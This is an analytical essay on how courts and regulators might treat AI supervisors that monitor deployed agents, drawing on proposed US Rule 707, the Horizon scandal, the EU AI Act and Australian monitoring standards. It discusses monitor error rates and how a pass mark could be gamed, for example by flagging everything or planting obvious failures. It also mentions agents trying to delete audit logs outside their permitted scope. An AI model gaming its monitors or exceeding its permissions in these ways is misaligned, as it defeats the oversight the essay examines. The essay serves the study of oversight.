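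Rules 902(13) and 902(14) deal with authenticity, or whether a record is what the party offering it claims. They let a certificate from a qualified person replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which the certifier often verifies by matching hashes. A tamper-evident log suits these rules well. But an authentic log can still contain a wrong verdict, and Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that certification under Rule 902(13) does not establish reliability.

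Judge Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system, but the committee was worried that it might not apply when the output reaches the jury without an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but does not know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to such evidence.

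The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In public comments, some lawyers saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and revised it instead. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence reliably. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

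Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. Experts who addressed the committee on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which arguably covers a simple rule engine. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

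The draft has no legal force, but its explanatory note is a good guide to what a careful judge might ask about a supervisor. Has anyone validated the supervisor in circumstances similar enough to those of the case? What records does it keep and delete, and can anyone reproduce its output? Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and can the other side get access to it?

The note also considers systems whose results nobody can explain, including supervisors that run on language models. It recommends that judges usually find such methods unreliable, but allows the party offering the output to rebut this with an expert who describes how developers trained the system and shows a low error rate in validation studies. Proving that a language-model supervisor is reliable would therefore depend mainly on its measured error rates.

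Ontario is considering its own rules. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the drafting subcommittee, describes a proposal that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. If the other side challenged the authenticity of AI evidence, the party offering it would have to show that its value as proof exceeds the risk of prejudice. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued that existing law can already cover these cases. The proposal was with the province's Attorney General in November 2026.

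### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required the party offering computer evidence to show that the machine was working properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999, and SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present rule to the repeal.

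The Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed the harm that relying on unproved findings can do. Horizon reported shortfalls in the accounts of subpostmasters, who ran local post offices, and prosecutors treated the shortfalls as evidence of theft or fraud. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Convictions rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. A jump like this after a change of software is a strong reason to check the software.

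In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts remotely. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. In May 2024, an Act of Parliament quashed convictions in bulk.

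The presumption can be rebutted. According to the EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it has to prove that it was working. But the defendant needs evidence of faults, and the other side usually holds the error records. An operator that accuses somebody based on a supervisor's flags is in the same position as the Post Office was, because it holds the logs, the test results and the list of known weaknesses.

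An AI supervisor can also be wrong without malfunctioning. The supervisor with 0.9% precision performed as its developers had measured, and 99% of its flags were false. A defendant could accept that it was "operating correctly" and still have good reason to dispute a flag, so a court needs the error rates and the base rate as well as proof that the software was running properly.

In January 2025 the ministry asked for views on reforming the presumption. It wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. BCS, the professional body for IT, reported the argument that changing the presumption would help defendants question computer evidence and put more of the burden on the party supplying it. Academics at PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, blamed the presumption for miscarriages of justice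 but warned that reform needs money for expertise and judicial training. In September 2026 the ministry's page still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no published outcome.

A return to section 69 would have drawbacks too, since a prosecutor might have to prove that a shop's till was working before relying on a receipt. The ministry's distinction would avoid some of this, but it would be harder to apply to a supervisor's log, which contains a recording of what the deployed system did and a judgement about it, with the judgement more in need of proof.

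### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains two duties that are directly relevant to a supervisor. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

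Article 72 requires suppliers to run a documented monitoring system after sale. They must actively collect and analyse data on how the AI system performs throughout its lifetime and use this data to assess whether the AI system still complies with the Act.

Article 14 and the Act's logging duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 72 covers the same high-risk systems, so in practice it should apply from those dates too. A refund chatbot would probably not be high-risk, but a system that screens job applicants would be.

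An automated supervisor can do much of the work under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which does not require a person to read each item. The supplier remains responsible for the conclusions. Under Article 14, an automated supervisor can only assist human overseers, because the text refers to oversight by "natural persons". For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, so a program would not count as one of the two.

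A person who reads only the supervisor's flags never sees the failures it misses. Article 14 sets no minimum sensitivity, but a company that counts this review as human oversight would find it hard to show that the oversight is effective without measuring the supervisor's sensitivity.

*Article 14 at runtime* goes further and argues that every consequential action by an agent needs its own decision and recorded reason. It also recommends giving each risk score an interval, because an overseer should treat a score of 0.4 with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.85 differently from one with a range of 0.35 to 0.45. Both requirements are the post's interpretations of the Act, which prescribes neither.

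A commenter, Remy Wehrung, objected that the more basic question is why anyone gave an agent permission to read, export and delete data. He added that a company with a closed supervisor could end up proving its compliance using a tool it is not allowed to inspect. Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes the open-source tool the post recommends, replied that records of actions let outsiders check the company's reasons for granting those permissions. The two positions are compatible, because a supervisor's log can show that an agent stayed within its permissions, but someone still has to justify them.

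### Monitoring duties and safety cases

The Australian Government's technical standard requires federal agencies to continuously monitor individual AI agents and how they interact with their environment. Agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central system that tracks which agents are running, their risks and costs, and whether they comply with regulations. The suggested checks include whether an agent stays within its permitted scope. For example, if an agent is not allowed to delete emails or audit logs, agencies should watch closely for attempts to do so.

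The monitoring criteria give no error rates, so an agency whose supervisor caught one breach in ten could truthfully say that it monitors its agents continuously. The duty ensures that monitoring takes place, but evidence of how much it detects has to come from elsewhere.

One way to supply that evidence is a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and examines how to apply it to the most advanced AI systems. The developer has to make the case, so critics do not have to prove that the system is dangerous.

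For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe to run without human approval of each refund. One supporting claim would be that the supervisor catches at least 90% of breaches. It caught 285 of the 300 planted breaches, and the interval's lower limit is about 92%, but this supports the claim only if the planted breaches resemble real ones. Once written out, that assumption becomes a claim that needs its own evidence, and the sample of 1,000 unflagged chats is far too small to provide it. A well-organised argument can look stronger than its weakest assumption, so a reviewer outside the development team should try to refute it.

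### Should there be a fixed pass mark?

None of *Daubert*, the draft of Rule 707, Article 14 or the Australian criteria sets a numerical threshold. There are good arguments for having one. Without it, a company can call whatever level of oversight it has achieved "effective". A pass mark published by a regulator also prevents companies from choosing a target after seeing their results, makes products comparable, and helps a small hospital or council that cannot work out its own costs.

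Opponents can point out that any single number is easy to game. A supervisor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%, and a developer can also raise its supervisor's score by planting obvious failures. A pass mark for precision would penalise operators of safer systems. The refund supervisor's precision is about 23% when 0.03% of chats are breaches, but it would be about 91% if 1% were, so the company could pass by letting its agent commit more breaches.

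The harm from a missed problem also varies by use. A miss rate of 5% may be acceptable when the deployed system handles refunds but not when it talks to suicidal users. Rao and colleagues describe validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as nascent, so a limit set now might reflect what current tests can measure more than what safety requires.

A pass mark is ambiguous unless it is clear whether the measured rate or the whole 95% interval must meet it. Suppose the required sensitivity is 95%. If the measured rate is enough, the refund supervisor passes with exactly 95%, but a supervisor with a true sensitivity slightly below 95% would also pass nearly half the time. If the whole interval must lie above the mark, the refund supervisor fails, and it would have needed to catch 293 of the 300 to pass.

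The objections apply most strongly to a single number for every supervisor, and much less to a number for a particular use. A regulator could require each operator to set limits on error rates before testing, with separate limits for severe failures, and to justify them by the harm at stake. It could also specify how operators choose the test items, who labels them and which end of the confidence interval must meet the limit. For a few severe and well-understood failures, such as a chatbot failing to give crisis contacts to a suicidal user, a common limit would also be reasonable, because no operator has a good reason to accept more errors than the others.
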